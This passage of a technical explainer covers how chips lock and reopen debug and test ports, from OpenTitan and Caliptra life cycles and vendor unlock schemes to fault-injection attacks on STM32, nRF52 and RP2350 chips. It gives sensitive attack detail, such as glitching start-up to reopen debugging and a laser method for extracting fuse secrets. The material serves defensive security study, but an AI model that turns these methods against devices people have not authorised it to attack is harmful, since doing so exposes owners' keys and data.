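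In return, the maker no longer has to guard an RMA token for each chip, and no thief, insider or government can get one from the maker. The test circuits are still in the silicon, though, and keeping them off depends on the chip reading its fuses correctly every time it starts.

The maker has to choose between PROD and PROD_END before the chip leaves the test states. A PROD chip can't move to PROD_END later, because one word would have to change from B back to A. A buyer who receives PROD chips and later decides not to trust the maker therefore can't simply have the return path closed.

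As a crude substitute, an owner could apparently freeze the chip in PROD by deliberately submitting wrong tokens. The controller allows a total of 24 state changes and attempted changes over the chip's life, and it counts each attempt before checking the token. This limit stops anyone from guessing a 128-bit token by trial and error, but a vandal could also use it up to prevent the maker from analyzing a returned chip. The count isn't part of the health measurement, so the identity key alone wouldn't show a remote party that an owner had frozen the chip.

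### What certification asks

The main certification schemes allow test and repair access on finished products but restrict what it can reach. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for products that hold cryptographic keys, permits a "maintenance role" for diagnostics and repair. The product must wipe all unprotected keys whenever someone enters or leaves that role.

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products. Its protection profile for smart-card chips, BSI-CC-PP-0084-2014, treats leftover test features as something an attacker may abuse. The maker has to limit what these features can do and when anyone can use them. After delivery, the features must not let anyone read or change the customer's data, reconstruct the software, or learn enough about the chip's defenses to help with another attack. Kömmerling and Kuhn recommended destroying the test circuit,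 but the profile doesn't require this.

OpenTitan's designers say that their life cycle may support the phases in this profile, which is much weaker than a certificate. The erasure before RMA resembles the FIPS rule, but the root key stays in the fuses, scrambled with a constant that is the same on every chip of the design. An evaluator would have to decide whether this scrambling counts as protection.

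### Finding badly wired locks before manufacture

Even a well-designed life cycle can be implemented incorrectly in hardware. Engineers write a chip's design as code before manufacture, and a mistake in that code is hard or impossible to patch afterwards.

MITRE, a US nonprofit, publishes a catalog of such mistakes, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and groups 12 of them as debug and test problems. CWE-1191 covers a debug or test port with a missing or faulty access check. CWE-1244 covers a port with different access levels where the designer has put an internal asset at the wrong level, so an untrusted tool can reach it. CWE-1234 covers a debug mode that overrides the locks on the chip's configuration, and CWE-1272 covers a failure to clear secrets before a change of debug or power state.

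MITRE's *Weaknesses in the 2025 CWE Most Important Hardware Weaknesses List* has 11 main entries, including CWE-1191 and CWE-1234. The other two weaknesses are in a supplement, which covers those that experts rated highly but that had too little data. The data may be scarce partly because chip makers have little reason to publish their mistakes.

Two of MITRE's worked examples come from the JTAG port of a chip design made for a 2021 hacking contest. The port was supposed to check a 512-bit password. In one example, the code used only 32 bits of the password the user entered and filled the rest with zeros, which reduced the number of possible passwords from 2^512 to about 4.3 billion. In the other, the port put no limit on wrong guesses. If a chip had both errors, an attacker making 100,000 guesses a second, an assumed but plausible speed, could unlock the port in 12 hours at most. The suggested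 fixes are to use all 512 bits and to stop accepting passwords after three failures.

MITRE also cites a real product in which JTAG stayed on while the boot code was running, so an attacker who was quick enough could extract encryption keys. OpenTitan avoids this by starting with access closed. Until the controller has read the fuses, it treats the chip as RAW, and the processor can't run any code until after that.

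Contest organizers have also planted bugs in OpenTitan itself. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports on three contests in 2024 and 2025. One of the bugs was in the part of the life-cycle controller that turns the state into signals, and it left both scan and debug on in PROD. The fuse codes described above would still have worked on that chip, but they would not have kept scan and debug off.

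Paria and colleagues found one bug by simulation, running the design as a program and looking for tests that fail. Another bug made the chip skip an integrity check on its boot code in certain test states, and they found it by scanning for suspicious coding patterns. A third let software read parts of an AES key, and they found it with a tool that traces where secret data can flow. They conclude that no single method is enough. They knew the design was faulty and had all its code, which made their task easier than checking a design that might have no bugs.

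Engineers can also write assertions, which are rules that a program can check against the design. A formal verification tool tries to prove that no sequence of inputs can break a rule. Checking the rule "Whenever the state is PROD, scan is off" would have caught the planted bug. Someone has to think of the rules first, and in 2026 several groups used language models to suggest them.

*CHARGE*, the tool that found the AES key surviving a reset, gives a language model a MITRE weakness class and a piece of chip code. The model identifies the relevant signals, describes how they should behave, and writes assertions to check that behavior. These assertions caught 27 of 42 known bugs in three contest designs. On the 2021 design, GPT-4.1 caught 11 of 14 bugs this way, compared with one when asked directly. In a JTAG module from the 2018 design, the tool caught three of four bugs and missed the fourth,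 a CWE-1244 weakness.

The model missed some bugs because it used the faulty code as a guide to correct behavior. The code for the 2021 debug port, for example, lacked a required step, and the model wrote an assertion that the faulty code satisfied. Module length also matters, since the modules with missed bugs averaged 872 lines and those with detected bugs averaged 355.

*Assertain* (Tarek, Saha and colleagues, 2026) combines the weakness classes with a description of the expected attacker. On a JTAG debug module, the tool generated 30 correct assertions, compared with 12 from GPT-5 alone. One of the tool's assertions requires the port to return zeros when it reports an error, so that leftover data doesn't leak.

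The number of correct assertions is a weak measure of security, and some of the assertions are strange. One requires a debug port to return either of two arbitrary constants, so a design that safely returned zeros would fail. Tarek and colleagues treat failures on code that looks sound as signs of a missing protection, which is sometimes right, but an engineer still has to review them. The models in both studies are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the scores probably understate what such tools can do now.

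Checking the code also can't show that the factory burned the right fuses. The i.MX6UL arrives with JTAG fully open, and a manufacturer that forgets a step will ship it that way. MITRE recommends testing finished chips as well, to make sure their debug and test ports aren't open by default.

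## Reopening access with passwords, challenges and signed certificates

A maker that wants to be able to reopen a closed port must give the chip a way to distinguish permitted requests from others. Designs range from a plain password to a signed message that can be used only once and on only one chip.

### Passwords

With a password, the chip checks what an outside tool sends against a value stored in its fuses. Caliptra uses this method while the chip is still in the factory. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of the chip's boot code, the tester sends a 256-bit token, and the boot code computes the token's SHA-512 hash and compares it with a hash in the fuses. Someone who read the fuses still wouldn't have the token, because nobody can recover it from the hash.

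The time a chip takes to compare passwords can also leak the password. If a chip stored a 32-byte password directly and stopped comparing at the first wrong byte, an attacker could time the refusals and find the bytes one by one, in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses. Caliptra's comparison takes the same time for every input, and even if it didn't, the hashing would hide most of the attacker's progress.

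The tester has to send the token itself, so anyone who records the traffic on the port can reuse it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) justifies this by saying that the factory unlock happens early, in an authorized company's building. The design uses signatures for chips that have left the building.

### The 56-bit response on i.MX chips

NXP's "secure" JTAG setting uses a challenge and response, which looks more sophisticated than a password. Freescale's *Configuring Secure JTAG for the i.MX 6 Series Family of Applications Processors* (2015) describes the exchange; NXP bought Freescale later that year. The debugging tool reads a challenge from the chip, finds the matching 56-bit response and sends it back. The chip opens the port if the response equals the one in its fuses, and any reset closes it again. Freescale meant the setting for returned products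 and field testing.

A challenge is usually a random number that changes every time, so an old response can't be reused. On these chips, the challenge is the unique device number that Freescale burned in at the factory. Neither the number nor the response ever changes, so someone who records one successful unlock can unlock that chip again at any time. In effect, each chip has a password, which the engineer looks up by device number.

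There are 2^56 possible responses, or about 7.2 × 10^16. At 100,000 guesses a second, the speed assumed above for the contest chip, trying them all would take about 22,800 years. An attacker would need half that time on average, which is still more than 1,000 years at ten times the speed.

Reusing a response across chips is a greater danger than guessing. The customer chooses the responses, and the easiest choice is to burn the same one into every chip. Freescale warns that anyone who learns it can then open all of them. Learning it may not be hard, since in Freescale's worked example the engineer types the response into a script file for the debugging tool. Every repair shop with a copy of that script could unlock the whole product line. Sharing a response also makes guessing faster, because an attacker with 10,000 such chips could divide the search among them and expect to finish in about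 14 months.

Freescale offers two alternatives. The customer can give each chip a random response and keep a database, which has to stay secret and available for as long as anyone might return a product. Or the customer can calculate each response from the device number. This needs no database, but Freescale cautions that it fails once somebody discovers the algorithm. A homemade algorithm has that weakness, but a standard keyed function could be public because only its key would need to be secret, and that key could stay on a guarded server instead of in every product.

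Digi describes the same 56-bit scheme for the newer i.MX8M Mini. NXP's *Secure JTAG for i.MXRT1170* (2021) lists a 128-bit response for another later chip. A response of that length is impractical to guess, but the extra length doesn't protect a response that someone has recorded or shared.

### Signed messages and certificates

Digital signatures let a chip verify unlock requests without storing a secret. The maker or the customer signs each request with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to forge one. To save fuses, the chip usually stores only a hash of the public key, and the request includes the full public key. An attacker who takes a chip apart and reads every fuse therefore learns nothing that would unlock another chip.

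AMD's Versal chips, which combine processors with reprogrammable logic, use a simple version. According to AMD's *Authenticated JTAG* (2026), a message signed with RSA or ECDSA can reopen the closed port. If the signature is bad, the chip either logs and ignores the message or goes into lockdown. The feature turns on automatically when the customer burns the hash of its public key into the chip, and turning it off permanently requires burning another fuse. A customer who only wanted signed startup code may therefore also get a debug unlock without having thought about it.

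Texas Instruments' *Secure Debug User Guide* describes a certificate for the company's K3 processors, signed by the customer, that names the chip, the level of access and the processor cores to open. Firmware on the chip checks the signature and the key's hash, then compares the device number in the certificate with the chip's own. It also rejects any certificate whose revision number is below a minimum set in the board's configuration. The core that runs this firmware stays closed even if the certificate lists it.

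The certificate doesn't include a response to a random challenge, so it can be reused on its chip until the customer raises the minimum revision. This might be convenient for a repair shop that needs the same access repeatedly.

Customers can also tell the firmware to skip the comparison of device numbers. A certificate with a device number of all zeros then opens every chip that has the same customer's key. Texas Instruments recommends against this wildcard in production and against ever signing a wildcard certificate with a production key. Such a certificate is a file that, even years later, would open any product shipped with wildcards allowed by mistake.

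Some of the other controls restrict less than they appear to. At four of the debug levels, all the ordinary cores are open, even those the certificate doesn't name, because a reset enables debugging on every one. Even if a customer turns off unlocking in the configuration, a boot loader can still open one type of core if its own certificate includes a debug extension. The customer has to sign that boot loader, so this is a risk mainly when an attacker has the customer's key.

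Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock* includes a random challenge, which the chip's security processor generates and the requester signs together with the command. The challenge stays the same until someone updates it, while an unlock lasts only until the next power-on or reset. A technician can therefore reuse one signed answer to unlock the chip after each reset during a repair, and updating the challenge afterwards invalidates that answer.

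Arm, whose processor designs all of these companies use, published a common protocol called *Authenticated Debug Access Control* (ADAC) in 2022. ADAC uses two kinds of signed document, whereas Texas Instruments uses one. A certificate specifies what access a key can be used to request, and may be valid for years. A token answers a single challenge and is signed with the key in the certificate. The owner of the main key can issue a limited certificate to a repair company and then return the main key to secure storage. STMicroelectronics uses ADAC in some of its STM32 microcontrollers.

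*ADAC (Authenticated Debug Access Control)*, from the open-source Trusted Firmware-M project, describes fine-grained access to parts of a device, depending on the device's life-cycle state. The chip's designer determines how well those parts are kept separate. Arm's standard doesn't cover the enforcement of the debug signals or the security of the physical link, so two chips that follow ADAC can differ greatly in how hard they are to open.

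### A code short enough to type

A signature is awkwardly long for a technician who has to copy the answer to a challenge by hand. On a common elliptic curve it takes 512 bits, or 103 characters in the encoding Google uses for its Chromebook laptops. For Cr50, the security chip in many Chromebooks, Google's engineers used a much shorter code. Source code from Chromium OS (2017) shows their method.

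For each challenge, the chip generates a new pair of keys. It combines the new private key with the Google server's public key, which is part of the firmware, to get a secret number. The challenge includes the chip's new public key, which the server combines with its own private key to get the same number.

An example with small numbers shows why the two results agree. Suppose a public key is the remainder when 5 raised to the power of the private key is divided by 23. If the chip's private key is 3, its public key is 10, because 5^3 = 125 leaves 10. If the server's private key is 7, its public key is 17, because 5^7 leaves 17. The chip then calculates 17^3 and the server calculates 10^7. Both leave 14, because both have the same remainder as 5^21. An eavesdropper sees only 10 and 17. He could find private keys this small by trial, so Google uses an elliptic curve, where nobody outside its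 server is supposed to be able to find them.

Both sides then calculate

code = first characters of HMAC(secret, chip's public key, board number, device number)

HMAC is a keyed hash, so only someone with the secret key can compute the code. The code is valid for one challenge on one device.

After three wrong guesses, the chip discards the challenge and waits at least ten seconds before making another. An eight-character code, for example, contains 40 bits. At three guesses every ten seconds, an attacker would need about 116,000 years on average to guess it, ten times as long as for the 56-bit i.MX response at the speed assumed above. Restarting the chip doesn't help, because it also waits ten seconds after startup.

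A disadvantage of the short code is that the chip must compute it in advance and hold it in memory, where an attacker who can read the memory will find it. The development version of the firmware even prints the expected code on the console. A chip that checks signatures doesn't hold a valid signature until someone sends one.

A correct code puts the chip into factory mode. Chromium OS's *Chrome OS RMA shim*, a guide to the repair software, describes using this "RMA Server Unlock" to turn off hardware write protection on a returned laptop. Chromium OS's *Google Security Chip (GSC) Case Closed Debugging (CCD)* describes a separate system for owners, with three privilege levels that they can adjust to make their device more open or more restricted.

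### Caliptra's production unlock, step by step

Caliptra 2.1 combines most of the protections above. Before an unlock, a second processor that runs the vendor's firmware copies the hashes of the unlock keys from the fuses into registers and records how many there are (eight by default). The exchange with the boot code then goes as follows.

1. Someone holds a particular pin on the chip high as the chip starts, and a tool sets a request bit. The pin is the hardware intent signal. When the hardware detects it, it wipes its working copies of the device secret and of the owner's added random bits.
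2. The tool sends a request that includes a level from 1 to 8.
3. The boot code replies with the chip's 32-byte device identifier and a new 48-byte random challenge.
4. The holder of the unlock keys signs the identifier, the level and the challenge twice, once with ECDSA P-384 and once with ML-DSA-87, a newer algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. The tool sends back the signed fields, both signatures and both public keys.
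5. The boot code looks up the hash for the requested level and compares it with a hash of the two public keys. If they match, it checks both signatures.
6. If both are good, the boot code turns on one of eight debug-level signals to the rest of the chip.

The boot code must also check that the reply contains the identifier and challenge it just sent. CHIPS Alliance doesn't list this check, but the random challenge would be useless without it.

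The pin prevents malicious software from starting an unlock by itself. Caliptra's later firmware can run the same exchange while the chip is running, but only if the pin was high when the chip started. An attacker with physical access to the board can presumably drive the pin high, which wipes the secrets before he has proved he is authorized. The wipe does no lasting harm, because the fuses still hold the original secrets and the chip reads them again after a normal restart. CHIPS Alliance calls the secrets "irreversibly destroyed" at one point but elsewhere describes the wipe as temporary.

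The levels are independent of one another. Each has its own key hash, and a successful request at level 3 turns on only the third signal (00000100). The lowest signal opens debugging on Caliptra itself and on the vendor's control processor. The vendor decides what the other signals do, and its own circuits ultimately grant or block access. For example, the vendor could give a data-center operator a key that opens a few status registers, and give only its failure laboratory a key that turns on scan in the main processor. Neither key would turn on Caliptra's own scan chains, which open only in the test states and in RMA.

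The tool's reply in step 4 is 7,500 bytes long, of which the ML-DSA key and signature take up 7,220. With ECDSA alone, the reply would need only 280 bytes. A data-center chip can easily handle the longer message, but the extra length may matter for a small microcontroller.

### Unlocking a PROD_END chip

On an OpenTitan chip, the PROD_END state permanently rules out debug and scan. PROD_END apparently doesn't mean the same thing in Caliptra, even though Caliptra reuses OpenTitan's life-cycle controller and state names.

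The state table in Caliptra's hardware specification has two rows for PROD_END. All the debug signals are off in one row, while in the other a successful unlock can turn on chip-level JTAG and the main chip's scan. According to the accompanying text, production debug is available in both PROD and PROD_END, and the two states differ only in that a PROD_END chip can never enter RMA.

Two passages suggest that a PROD_END chip can't be unlocked. The paragraph on the registers that let the vendor turn on scan mentions only PROD, and the access table in the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide has a row for an unlocked PROD chip but none for an unlocked PROD_END chip. These look more like omissions than rules, since the rest of the hardware specification consistently allows the unlock in both states. A buyer should assume that whoever holds the unlock keys can open a PROD_END chip.

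To prevent this, a vendor could leave the fuses for the unlock-key hashes blank and lock them. An attacker would then need a pair of public keys whose hash is all zeros, and nobody knows how to find one. The vendor could also record the number of unlock keys as zero, because the boot code refuses any level above that number. Both methods rely on the second processor copying the values accurately.

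Caliptra is stricter than OpenTitan about entering the RMA and SCRAP states. The chip discards a request to enter either state unless someone asserts a separate pin, so an attacker who has taken over the software can't scrap chips remotely.

### Whether a production chip should have a temporary unlock

OpenTitan's designers decided against any temporary unlock in production. They argue that the chip would have to limit the unlock by both time and number of restarts, which requires a locked timer and a restart count in permanent storage. It would also have to require a signed answer to a fresh challenge, so that nobody could reuse an old answer. While these objections mostly concern the extra work, the designers' more fundamental objection is that an outsider can take over the chip through the open port without the processor detecting it, which they consider too dangerous for a production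 chip.

CHIPS Alliance, by contrast, lists debugging in production as a requirement. The case for it is strongest for large processors, because a data-center processor can cost many thousands of dollars and a chip that goes through RMA never returns to service. With a temporary unlock, an engineer can examine the chip in its own server, restart it and put it back to work. Examining a chip where it failed has limited value. It helps because vendors often can't reproduce a fault in their own laboratories, but the unlock normally starts with a restart, which erases the record of what the chip was doing when it failed.

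Caliptra only partly meets the objections. It uses a fresh challenge every time. The wipe in step 1 removes the secret behind the chip's normal identity, so an outsider who takes over an unlocked chip shouldn't be able to pass it off as a locked one. But the wipe covers only Caliptra's own secrets. To protect a customer's data elsewhere on the chip, the vendor has to build a circuit that acts on Caliptra's warning signal. The procedure also lacks the time limit that OpenTitan's designers thought necessary. Because a server can run for months between restarts, a port left open by mistake can stay open that long.

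Both choices are defensible for the chips their designers had in mind. A faulty OpenTitan chip is cheap to replace, so its maker loses little by discarding it. Caliptra is built into an expensive processor, so its designers accept some extra risk to avoid discarding the whole processor. OpenTitan's rule is the better choice for someone who cares mainly about protecting the root of trust and not about repair costs.

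### How unlock keys fail

| Failure | Where it can happen | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: an attacker reuses a recorded answer | i.MX, where the response never changes | A new random challenge for each attempt, covered by the signature |
| Shared secret: what opens one chip opens them all | i.MX, if the customer burns in one response everywhere | A different secret in each chip, or only public keys on the chip |
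| Wildcard: one certificate opens every chip | Texas Instruments, if the configuration allows it | A device number that the chip always checks |
| Stolen signing key | Every signature scheme | Hardware security modules, and separate keys for each batch or level to limit the damage |
| No revocation: a stolen key works forever | Caliptra's unlock keys | Revocation fuses, or a key that the maker can replace |

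Random challenges also help when a thief can use a signing key but can't copy it because it is stored in a hardware security module. If each chip issues a random challenge, an employee with an afternoon's access to the signing server could unlock only the chips he had connected at the time. With Texas Instruments' certificates, he could sign one for every device number on a list and keep them to use later.

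If a thief copies an unlock key, the maker has to make the chips stop accepting it. Caliptra's fuse map has revocation bits for the keys that sign firmware, including up to 16 sets of vendor keys, and for the owner's keys, but none for unlock keys. The factory burns up to eight unlock-key hashes into each chip and locks them. Unless the vendor adds its own way to revoke them, a stolen unlock key will work for the life of every chip that has its hash.

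The thief would still need physical access to each chip, and would find the device secret wiped. These are serious obstacles for someone who wants to spy on a stranger's server. The chip's owner, however, already has physical access, and although the wipe protects the secret, the owner can still change how the rest of the chip behaves while it is unlocked.

Texas Instruments gives its customers one spare root key. The chip supports two, and a fuse setting determines which is active. Google's engineers put the server's public key in Cr50's firmware with a key number, so they can presumably replace the key with an update. A laptop that never gets the update will continue to accept codes made with the old key.

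NXP's customers have a cruder remedy for a leaked response key. They can burn fuses that permanently switch the port from secure JTAG to no debugging on every device they can still reach. Freescale recommends burning at least the lock that stops software from overriding the port's setting. If a customer has also burned the lock that prevents further writing to the fuses, it can't make the switch, and the port stays in secure mode with a key that other people know.

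### Old signature algorithms in read-only memory

If boot code in read-only memory checks the unlock, nobody can change the signature algorithm after the chip is made. Most of the schemes above depend on RSA or elliptic curves. AMD accepts either, Silicon Labs uses an elliptic curve, and Arm's 2022 version of ADAC lists both but no algorithm meant to resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key. An advance in mathematics might make this possible without a quantum computer.

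If either happens, website operators can update their software. A chip maker has to choose the algorithm before manufacture and judge whether it will outlast the product, because a chip with only an ECDSA check in its boot code will still accept ECDSA ten years later.

Storing only a hash of the public key gives a little protection, because an attacker can't try to break a key he hasn't seen. But every signed unlock message reveals the key. Texas Instruments' customers use the same root keys for debugging and secure boot, so every firmware image they ship presumably contains the public key too.

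Caliptra's boot code requires both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature, so a forger has to break both algorithms. Keeping ECDSA makes sense because ML-DSA is newer, and researchers have had much less time to look for flaws in it. Breaking a signature algorithm doesn't help anyone find a long random password, so Caliptra's factory token would still be secure if both algorithms were broken.

Owners of existing chips have fewer options. AMD's customers can burn a fuse that permanently disables authenticated JTAG, but they also lose their own access. On Cr50 and Texas Instruments' processors, firmware performs the check, so an update could in principle add a new algorithm. The chip would still have to verify that update, and if its boot code uses the old algorithm to do so, an attacker who can forge the old signatures can install their own firmware and doesn't need the debug port.

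## Defeating the lock with voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults

A signature check protects a debug port only if the chip performs the check correctly and acts on the result. An attacker can prevent this with fault injection, briefly disturbing the chip with a dip in its supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light so that it makes an error but keeps running.

A voltage dip slows a chip's transistors, so some signals arrive late, a flip-flop stores the wrong value, and the processor may skip an instruction. The dip affects everything on the same supply. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil above the chip disturbs a smaller region, and a laser aimed through the back of the silicon can change single bits. Most faults are useless to the attacker. *Informational Notice IN-133* (2020), a warning from the wireless chip maker Nordic Semiconductor, estimates that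 finding a useful one can take hundreds or thousands of attempts, but that the attack is reproducible after that.

Suppose a burned fuse means "debugging disabled". When the chip starts, a circuit reads the fuse and copies its value into a register, which controls the debug port. A fault can corrupt the value while it is being read or copied, or change the register later. In each case the port opens although the fuse is still burned. After a restart the port is closed again, and someone who inspected the fuses would find nothing wrong.

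### STM32 and nRF52

STMicroelectronics' STM32 microcontrollers (small processors with built-in memory) have three levels of readout protection, numbered 0 to 2. VoidStar Security's *Glitching in 3D* (2024) explains that at level 1 a debugger can read the working memory but not the flash, which holds the program and any stored keys. Level 2 closes the debug port. The chip stores the protection level in flash instead of a fuse, but still has to read it every time it starts.

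According to Obermaier and Tatschner (2017), in *Shedding too much Light on a Microcontroller’s Firmware Protection*, the chip stores its protection level together with a copy in which every bit is flipped, so a mismatch between the two indicates an error. But Schink, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Unlock the Door to my Secrets, but don’t Forget to Glitch*, explain that when the hardware detects an error in copying the settings to a register, it lowers the protection level. An attacker therefore only needs to cause a detectable error, not produce a particular value. OpenTitan, by contrast, treats an invalid permission signal as "off".

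The best-known target was the Trezor, a small device that stores its owner's cryptocurrency keys. The security laboratory of Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, noted that Trezor's makers had correctly set the chip to level 2, but that a voltage fault at start-up could reliably lower it to level 1, which exposed the working memory. To get the wallet's seed, the secret behind all its keys, the team also had to read the flash. According to a mailing-list summary, *First Public Demonstration of STM32 Flash Readout Attack by Voltage Glitching*, they used a fault to exploit the chip's bootloader as well.

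The attack took about fifteen minutes with the wallet, according to Hackaday's *Hacking Hardware Bitcoin Wallets* (2021), and badly damaged it because the team had to desolder the processor. The damage would make it hard for a spy to return the device unnoticed, but it would not matter to a thief who only wanted the money.

STMicroelectronics has published a security bulletin on physical attacks against this chip family, but the chips remained in use. Ledger, which sells a competing wallet, took apart a later Trezor wallet, the Safe 3, and found an STM32F429 with custom markings.

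In the original versions of Nordic's nRF52 chips, the debug port was open by default and a stored setting closed it. In 2020 a researcher who uses the name LimitedResults showed that a fault injected at start-up could make this setting fail (*Debug Resurrection on nRF52 Series*). CNX Software's *Nordic Semi nRF52 WiSoCs are Susceptible to Debug Resurrection using APProtect Bypass* reports that the attack worked on a development board and a Bluetooth mouse. Nordic confirmed that the weakness affected every version of every chip in the series. It advised keeping attackers away from the device or detecting when someone opens the case, which doesn't help if the attacker owns the device.

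Nordic Semiconductor's *Informational Notice IN-141* (2021) describes a new revision of the nRF52840 that reverses the default and leaves the factory with the debug port closed. To open it, a developer has to erase the chip, store a particular value, and install software that opens the port again at each start. A failed read of the stored setting should now leave the port closed. Nordic's *Working with the nRF52 Series' improved APPROTECT* lists seven chips with the same improvement.

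Customers had to rebuild their software with newer tools to get the fix's full protection. Nordic also kept selling the old revision of the nRF52840 under the old order codes, so a manufacturer that reordered the same part would have received the weaker lock.

### The RP2350 challenge

Neither of those families was designed to resist faults. Raspberry Pi's RP2350, a microcontroller released in 2024 that sells for about a dollar, is a harder test. Its fuses are antifuses, which form a connection when programmed instead of breaking one. The chip keeps eight copies of each critical flag, including the one that disables debugging. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, 2026) explains that the chip treats a flag as set if at least three copies are set. To make a set flag appear unset, an attacker has to make at least six of the eight copies read as 0. If a fault had a 1% chance of making each copy read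 as 0, independently of the others, it would succeed about three times in 100 billion.

The chip also has four glitch detectors, which reset it when they sense a disturbance. Its redundancy coprocessor checks that the boot code runs its steps in the right order and halts the chip if it doesn't.

Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a 128-bit secret from the fuse memory of a locked chip. Nobody managed it within the first month, so the company extended the deadline to the end of the year and doubled the prize. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports four valid entries, and the company paid the full $20,000 for each.

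*Hacking the RP2350* describes how one winner, Cullen, attacked the chip's start-up process. Before the start-up circuit reads the security settings from the fuse memory, it reads a guard word, a fixed pattern that it can check. If the memory's power fails, the guard word should come back wrong, and the circuit should then reject the settings. But when the memory loses power, it can keep returning the last word it read successfully. Cullen cut the power just after the circuit had read the guard word, so the circuit received the same pattern again in place of the settings.

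That pattern happens to have a 0 in the position of the flag that disables debugging. It also switched the chip from its secured Arm processor cores to its unsecured RISC-V cores. The chip therefore started with debugging allowed, and reading the secret was easy. The eight copies didn't help because they all returned the same wrong word. The three-in-100-billion figure applies only if the copies fail independently, but they all depended on one power supply.

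The other attacks went around different protections:

- Marius Muench used a voltage fault to skip one instruction, which made the chip restart into unsigned code. The code that accepts restart commands had protection against faults, but the code that carries them out assumed that its inputs were already safe.
- Kévin Courdesses used a laser to make the chip check the signature on genuine firmware and then run different firmware.
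- The security company Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, used two electromagnetic faults to stop the boot code from locking part of the fuse memory.
- The security company IOActive read the antifuses directly with a focused ion beam. This isn't a fault attack, since the chip doesn't have to be running.

*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) explains how two of these attacks got past the glitch detectors. The designers had calibrated the detectors for the chip's normal clock speed, but the bootloader that Muench attacked runs on a slower clock. The detectors also sit at fixed places on the chip, so an electromagnetic pulse aimed elsewhere may not trigger them. Muench's attack still took months, and many of the approaches he tried failed.

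IOActive's method couldn't separate two neighboring antifuses, and showed only whether at least one of them was programmed. A customer can therefore protect a key by storing each bit next to its complement, so that the pairs 01 and 10 look identical in the image. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) warns that an attacker could probably defeat this too by using the ion beam to disconnect the complements, but the company hadn't tried it.

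In 2025 Raspberry Pi released the A4, a redesign that changed only the chip's wiring layers. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the A4 blocks all the attacks except the ion beam, and the company withdrew the remaining stock of the first version. This is a better response than Nordic's, but it couldn't fix chips already in products, and Raspberry Pi had sold over half a million boards by then. Owners of the older chips could block two of the attacks by changing settings, which meant losing some features, but they had no defense against Cullen's attack or the laser.

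### Plin's attack on the A4

Plin, an intern at Ledger, attacked the redesigned chip and reported the findings to Raspberry Pi in July 2026. Plin targeted DEBUGEN, a register that overrides the fuse flag and lets trusted software reopen debugging while the chip is running. Plin wanted to use a laser to set two bits in the register, one that enables debugging on one of the chip's two cores and one that gives the debugger access to protected memory.

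The first problem was to find the register. The chip's documentation describes what each bit does but doesn't show where the bits are on the silicon. Plin found them by photographing the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch. A bit that stays at 0 or 1 gives off very little, so Plin ran a program that flipped chosen bits over and over. It wrote a pattern M to the register in a way that replaces the old contents R with

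R ⊕ M

so that every bit with a 1 in M flips, and a second write flips it back. Plin then ran the same program with a different M and subtracted one image from the other. Most of the light comes from the processor, the clock and other circuits that behave identically in both runs, and the subtraction removes it. What remains should come from the bits that differ.

The signal was so weak that slow changes in the camera could hide it. For example, the second exposure in each pair tended to differ from the first by an amount s, whichever bits were flipping. The difference A − B therefore includes −s when A comes first and +s when B comes first. Plin alternated the order and averaged the results, which cancels s if it stays the same. Each of the five comparisons took about 11 hours of exposures.

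The images gave three candidate regions. Plin searched part of one with the laser, covering 82.3 square micrometers, or about 0.006% of the chip's logic area. This area contained two spots, 1.7 micrometers apart, where pulses set the two bits he needed. No pulse set the corresponding bits for the other core. Plin didn't find out why, since one core was enough.

The register has lock bits that stop software from changing it until the next reset. The laser set the debug bits despite the lock because it acts directly on the circuit. In the successful attacks, it also set all the lock bits, which stopped software from closing the port again.

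Plin then locked the chip as the challenge required, permanently disabling debugging and setting the glitch detectors to their highest sensitivity. With the laser already calibrated, the attack opened the debug port in as little as five seconds, using only the chip's debug connection for feedback. The port stayed open without further laser pulses.

Opening the port wasn't enough to get the secret, because the chip's firmware blocks access to that part of the fuse memory at every normal start. But the RP2350 has a recovery function, available even when debugging is disabled, that restarts the chip and stops it before any firmware runs. At that point the stored settings still let trusted code read the secret, because only the firmware tightens them. After a recovery restart, Plin repeated the laser attack, with no need to hurry, and read all 128 bits of the test secret.

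All eight copies of the fuse flag held the correct value throughout. They protect the setting in storage and while the chip reads it, but one unprotected register can then override it. Plin concludes that the redundancy should extend from the fuses to the register that grants access. Firmware can't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can stop it before it reacts or prevent it from running at all.

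Plin tested only one chip, and found the two spots on it before locking it, using a program that a locked chip would not run. A real attacker would have to find the spots on a practice chip and then hit the same spots on the target. This would probably work, because every A4 has the same layout, but Plin didn't test it. Reaching the back of the silicon requires destructive preparation of each chip, and the equipment cost about $250,000.

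### What the attacks cost

Every attack in the table has to be repeated on each chip, but the research behind it can be reused, and for the cheaper attacks that research is most of the work.

| Attack | Equipment | Preparation | Work on each further chip | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32, voltage | Basic voltage tools cost under $33 | Kraken's team desoldered the chip | About 15 minutes | Bulletin from the maker; hard to fix in software |
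| nRF52, voltage | "Relatively low-cost", according to Nordic | Access to the circuit board | Repeat the fault | New revision that starts closed |
| RP2350, power cut during fuse readout | Well under $1,000 | Irreversible changes to the chip | Modify the chip, repeat the fault | A4 |
| RP2350, voltage fault on restart | Inexpensive | No changes to the chip | Repeat the fault | A4, or a fuse setting |
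| RP2350, two electromagnetic faults | No published estimate | No changes to the chip | Repeat both faults | A4, or disabling the USB bootloader |
| RP2350, laser on signature check | Under €1,000, homemade | Grind away part of the package | Open the chip, aim the laser | A4 |
| RP2350, ion beam | Several hundred thousand dollars, or $400–600 an hour to rent | Open the chip and expose the fuse memory | 1–2 days | None in A4; storing complements helps |
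| RP2350 A4, laser on debug register | About $250,000 | Destructive | Open the chip, aim the laser | None yet in silicon |

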